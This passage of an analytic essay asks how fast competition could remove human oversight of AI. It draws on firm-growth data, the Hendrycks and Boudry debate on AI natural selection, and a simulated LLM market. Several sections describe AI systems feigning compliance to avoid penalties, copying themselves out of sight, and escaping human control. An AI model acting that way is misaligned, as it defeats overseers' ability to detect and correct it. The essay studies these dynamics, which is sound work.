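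The researchers collected data every two hours between November 2014 and November 2016, and kept about 14,000 servers for the analysis. They weighted each server by its number of members, much as we weight firms by sales. The trait was the proportion of a server's rules of a given type, and fitness was the growth in its membership.

Selection favoured administrative rules, since servers where they made up a larger proportion gained members relative to the others, but administrators tended to reduce that proportion on their own servers. Selection also favoured information rules. The study found no significant effect of either selection or changes of practice for communication or trade rules. The median server lasted only nine weeks, so turnover was far higher than among companies, yet changes of practice still opposed selection for administrative rules.

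The signs of the two effects are more reliable than their sizes. Zhong and colleagues estimated both effects by fitting a straight line to 23 points in time, which assumes that the strength of selection stayed constant. With data on every server, they could have calculated the two terms of the Price equation directly for each month. They also left out about 70,000 servers that survived less than a month, and selection may have acted most strongly on those.

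The paper calls everything other than selection "stochastic", but that category includes deliberate choices and imitation as well as chance. A rule that administrators consistently remove for a good reason would look the same in these data as one they remove at random.

### Acting on expected competition

A manager can drop oversight in response to competition before that competition has had any effect. If the claims firm with oversight dismisses its reviewers, its profit immediately rises by 25 percent, even though they were reducing its annual growth by only about one percentage point.

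The weak link between profit and growth makes selection slow, but it doesn't reduce the profit a manager gains by cutting costs. A monopoly would save the same 20 cents a claim, so a firm can have a strong reason to drop oversight even in a market with no selection.

Investors can add to this pressure. In the second quarter of 2026, 76 percent of the leaders KPMG surveyed said that pressure to show value to investors or the board would influence their AI strategy over the next six months. KPMG did not ask whether this pressure led them to cut oversight, but the survey does show that managers of large firms answer to people who can demand savings long before any customers leave.

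Managers may also overestimate how much oversight slows growth. Suppose they believe that it reduces a firm's growth by ten percentage points a year when the true figure is one. They would then have good reason to dismiss their reviewers immediately, and market results would be slow to reveal the mistake, because luck makes a one-point gap hard to detect. If most firms acted on the same belief, soon too few would still have oversight for anyone to measure the gap.

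Expectations can also lead firms to adopt oversight. A firm that expects customers or insurers to demand human review may hire reviewers before it loses any contracts. A firm that has dismissed its reviewers can hire new ones if its managers change their minds, as long as people with the right skills are still available.

To find out how much expectations matter, researchers could look at firms' sales before they dropped oversight. If most firms had been losing market share to rivals without reviewers, actual competition was probably an important cause. If their market share was stable, savings or expectations would be a better explanation.

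## What would make selection against oversight fast?

Most of the growth gaps estimated so far are for manufacturers before 2008, but Dan Hendrycks expects competition to act much faster on AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems will probably meet all three, so Hendrycks thinks the only open question is how intense selection among them will be.

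He expects selection to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if many different ones exist, or if companies or countries compete hard. He says the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and several AI generations could fit into a few minutes. He cites Fisher's theorem for the claim that more variation means faster adaptation. He writes that anyone who thinks selection will be negligible has to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that they will hardly compete.

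The growth gap due to human oversight could also be small. If reviewers slowed growth by only one percentage point a year, the claims market would lose oversight slowly, even with thousands of different AI agents, fierce price competition and weekly software updates. Variation among the agents would speed up this loss only if it were correlated with oversight.

### Breeding or blind selection?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to a different part of the argument. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so many breeds became docile. As long as people decide which AI systems to build, sell and copy, selection favours the traits those people want.

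Hendrycks anticipated this reply, arguing that competition dictates most of what developers choose, so their choices are natural selection in practice. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and an airline with a bad record could fail. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has far more uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works.

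This is a good argument against assuming that competition always erodes safety. It applies less well to human oversight, because oversight is a trait of the firms that choose the AI systems, not of the systems themselves. A firm can choose an obedient AI system and then stop checking it. The aviation example also depends on customers and regulators noticing failures. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never find out that nobody checked the decision.

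Boudry and Friederich add that companies copy each other's ideas, which mixes their lines of descent and weakens natural selection. In the Price equation, however, this copying is part of the transmission effect, which can remove oversight faster than selection does.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make a system harder to control. Imperfect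 attempts to control reproduction would also favour systems that can evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He also denied that selection becomes blind when many users choose independently, pointing out that thousands of breeders with different aims produced today's dog breeds. He does expect some AI systems to eventually escape human control over their copying, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks the result would probably resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software.

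In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry countered that animal breeders also relied on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

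The point about rare failures applies to reviewers too, since managers seldom see the failures reviewers prevent. But neither side estimates how fast selection would act, and Müller and colleagues advise caution about timescales. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds to separate breeder settings from ecosystem settings. To predict how fast competition would remove oversight, we would need to measure the growth gap and what determines it.

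### When people are the slowest step

The growth gap could be very large if firms had to wait for people before expanding. A firm that has people approve each step of a long project can lose most of its output, as in the earlier example of the waiting AI agent, and a shortage of reviewers could have a similar effect.

Suppose customers will buy everything a new industry can supply. Firms without reviewers double their sales every year by renting more computers. Overseen firms need reviewers in proportion to their sales and can find and train only 20 percent more reviewers each year, so their sales grow by only 20 percent a year. The log growth rates are 0.69 and 0.18, so the growth gap is 0.51, and the overseen share falls from 90 to 10 percent in less than nine years.

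The same hiring limit would have no effect in a mature market where demand for an overseen firm's product grows 3 percent a year, because the firm could easily hire enough reviewers. Fast selection of this kind is therefore most likely in new industries, where oversight is also least likely to be common at the start because founders can build companies without it.

Selection can also be fast when checking costs more than the profit margin. Suppose better AI cuts the other costs in the claims market from $10.00 to $1.00 a claim and competition lowers the price to $1.10, while checking still costs 20 cents. The overseen firm spends $1.20 on each claim and loses 10 cents. If it has reserves worth half a year's sales, it can continue for five and a half years before it has to close, raise new money or dismiss its reviewers.

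A firm can survive for a very long time with a cost that only reduces its profit, but not with one that causes a permanent loss. We can learn little about permanent losses from the data on firm growth, because most firms in the data presumably covered their costs. The overseen firm could still survive if its customers would pay 10 cents more for a checked decision, or if AI made checking cheaper too.

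### Generations of AI and generations of firms

Hendrycks is right that short generations can turn a small disadvantage into a large one. A type that loses 1 percent relative to its rival each generation loses about 1 percent a year if generations last a year, and about 12 percent a year if they last a month.

Lo and Zhao give an example of what could happen after people lose control over which AI systems may copy themselves. In it, AI families give up 5 percent per cycle to serve people and gain no advantage from doing so. A family that always serves people keeps about 8 percent of its relative size after 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao take as one human generation. Their range for a generation is 25 to 120 cycles. The family would keep 28 percent after 25 cycles and 0.2 percent after 120.

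The growth gap in this example is about 5 percentage points per year if a cycle lasts a year and 21 points if it lasts three months.

Their simulations of what happens after control ends gave much longer times, with medians of 600 to 2,200 cycles, because they follow a population until it comes close to its new best mix. By that point its families behave almost alike, whereas the 5 percent example compares opposite extremes.

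In the earlier case, a shared failure has a 5 percent chance of happening each cycle, serving people reduces a system's growth factor by 10 percent, and after a failure people restore only the systems that served them. The family that grows fastest in the long run has half its systems serve people. It outgrows a family in which all of them do by 1.7 percent per cycle, so its relative size increases tenfold in about 140 cycles. It outgrows a family in which 60 percent serve people by less than 0.1 percent per cycle, so the same increase takes about 2,500 cycles. Similarly, competition might remove firms that check every decision long before it separates firms that check 10 percent of decisions from firms that check 12 percent.

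In the model, an AI family that serves people can pay for 5 percent fewer copies of itself in every cycle. These cycles are not generations of firms, and a claims firm that installs a new AI model every month doesn't lose 5 percent of its customers each time. Customers can switch only when they are free to leave and a rival has the capacity to take them. The growth gaps estimated from company accounts are already yearly, so multiplying them by the number of model updates would be a mistake.

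The table shows what would happen if overseen firms lost 1 percent of their size relative to other firms every time customers chose between them.

| How often customers choose | Growth gap per year | Years from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 point | 440 |
| Monthly | 12 points | 37 |
| Weekly | 52 points | 8.5 |
| Daily | 365 points | 1.2 |

Most insurers probably choose a claims processor yearly or less often. But a company could use software that sends each task to whichever AI service is cheapest that day. If the software compared prices and ignored errors, and if the cheaper services could add computers quickly, human oversight could disappear from the market in a few years, even if checking cost very little.

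### Penalties and pretence

Regulators could reverse selection against oversight by penalising firms without it. Lo and Zhao's model of human control suggests that this works only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. In the model, people penalise AI systems they judge to be serving only themselves, but they sometimes judge wrongly. A system can comply, ignore the rules, or spend resources either to look compliant or to copy itself where people can't see it.

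In their example, people misjudge 10 percent of systems. Real compliance reduces the number of copies a system makes by 10 percent, pretence by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent. Compliant systems grow fastest if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. If the penalty is weaker, systems that ignore the rules grow fastest. If it is stronger, pretenders do, because people sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake, while pretenders in the model always avoid the penalty. With a 90 percent penalty, pretenders grow 3.7 percent faster per cycle than compliant systems.

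A fine for having no reviewers could have the same effect on firms. If inspectors checked only whether each decision had a person's approval, and sometimes fined careful firms over missing paperwork, firms might do best by paying people to approve everything without looking. The measured overseen share would then be high, but the AI systems would run almost unchecked.

Lo and Zhao also find that a penalty has no lasting effect if nothing else favours compliance once it ends. The longer people take to start rewarding compliant systems, the longer those systems need to recover. If they lost ground at 5 percent per cycle for 50 cycles and then gained an equal advantage, they would need another 50 cycles to recover.

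### A simulated market of AI agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether selection can remove a useful trait that nobody pays for. They put 20 AI agents in a market for arithmetic. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same question, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

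Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, asked the model to rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent.

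Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This showed how prompts change when the model keeps rewriting them and profit plays no part. They ran each condition ten times with the same ten sets of questions.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
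|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the token condition, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but went bankrupt sooner. Later prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either.

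The neutral condition makes this result more convincing. Accuracy there rose from 38 to 67 percent, which was not statistically significant but suggests that rewriting alone may make prompts more thorough. Selection in the token condition therefore probably worked against a tendency towards better answers. Part of the improvement to 94 percent in the accuracy condition may have come from the rewriting.

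The token market sorted its agents strongly, judging by which lineages survived. Turnover was nearly the same in both conditions: an average of 1.99 agents per round went bankrupt in the token market, and the researchers removed two per round in the neutral condition. Yet the token market eliminated nearly 19 of the 20 founding lineages, while chance alone eliminated about 13 in the neutral runs. In eight of the ten market runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

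Some of this extra loss could be due to luck. New agents in the token market descended from only five possible parents, so a few lineages would have spread quickly even if profits had been random. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of selection against careful work, because random profits would not have lowered accuracy in run after run.

For firms, the experiment shows that competition can remove checking whenever checking costs money and customers pay the same for right and wrong answers, even if nobody decides that accuracy is unimportant. An insurer would create similar conditions by paying for each processed claim and never auditing the decisions.

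We can't infer from the experiment how quickly this would happen among firms, partly because a round doesn't correspond to any number of months or years. An average agent in the first round of the token condition spent 309 units to earn 100, and at that rate it would go bankrupt in its fifth round, whereas checking costs the claims firm only about 2 percent of its spending. The agents also had the same model and questions, so their prompts accounted for most of the lasting differences in profit, while a firm's growth depends on luck and many other factors.

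No customer in the experiment could leave after a wrong answer, and no condition charged for both tokens and errors. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing charges for both next, and note that inaccurate agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work. The agents' written reasoning is only a rough equivalent of human oversight, because it can improve an answer but gives nobody the power to stop the system.

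### Linked traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token condition because it was correlated with token use, which affected profit. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and almost as high in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it. This model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps.

Traits can also be correlated across firms. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe call selection "confounded" when the effects of several traits are mixed together. Good management, as in the earlier example, can hide the cost of oversight this way. A correlation with some other advantage can also make oversight rarer, or help it spread, for decades.

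Suppose half of a market has oversight, and reviewers slow a firm's growth by one percentage point a year. Some firms also use new software that adds ten points. Only 20 percent of the overseen firms' sales come from firms with the software, compared with 80 percent for the others. The growth gap at the start is then

1 + 10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 7 percentage points

Six of the seven points come from the software. The table compares this market with one where no firm has the software and one where firms have it but oversight costs nothing.

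| Year | Cost of oversight only | Software advantage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 48% | 36% | 34% |
| 20 | 45% | 27% | 23% |
| 50 | 38% | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 27% | 20% | 8% |

The overseen share falls to 27 percent in twenty years even when oversight costs nothing. Someone who measured the growth gap in this market would find competition selecting against oversight and might advise managers to dismiss their reviewers, but doing so would not help any firm grow.

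The decline caused by the software stops when the overseen share reaches 20 percent. By then nearly all the remaining firms have the software, including the overseen ones, so it no longer gives either type an advantage. If oversight also costs one point, its share keeps falling, but only at the slow rate this cost produces. A forecast that assumed a constant gap of seven points would put the overseen share after fifty years at 3 percent instead of 13 percent.

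The link can also favour oversight. If firms with the software made 80 percent of the overseen firms' sales but only 20 percent of the other firms' sales, the overseen share would rise from 50 to about 72 percent in 35 years. It would then fall, returning to 50 percent only after about 139 years. For the first 35 years, competition would seem to favour firms with reviewers, even though reviewers slowed growth from the beginning.

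Comparing otherwise similar firms would reveal the one-point cost of oversight only if enough firms had each combination of traits. In the token market, hardly any agents could have been both brief and accurate, so a similar comparison would have had few cases.

How long a linked advantage keeps eroding oversight depends on whether firms can gain the advantage without giving up oversight. An overseen firm can buy the new software and keep its reviewers, which would end its disadvantage sooner than the table suggests. But it can't let an AI agent work at full speed while a person approves every step. If customers reward speed, competition will keep selecting against step-by-step approval, though a firm could still have people check the finished work and stop the agent when something goes wrong.
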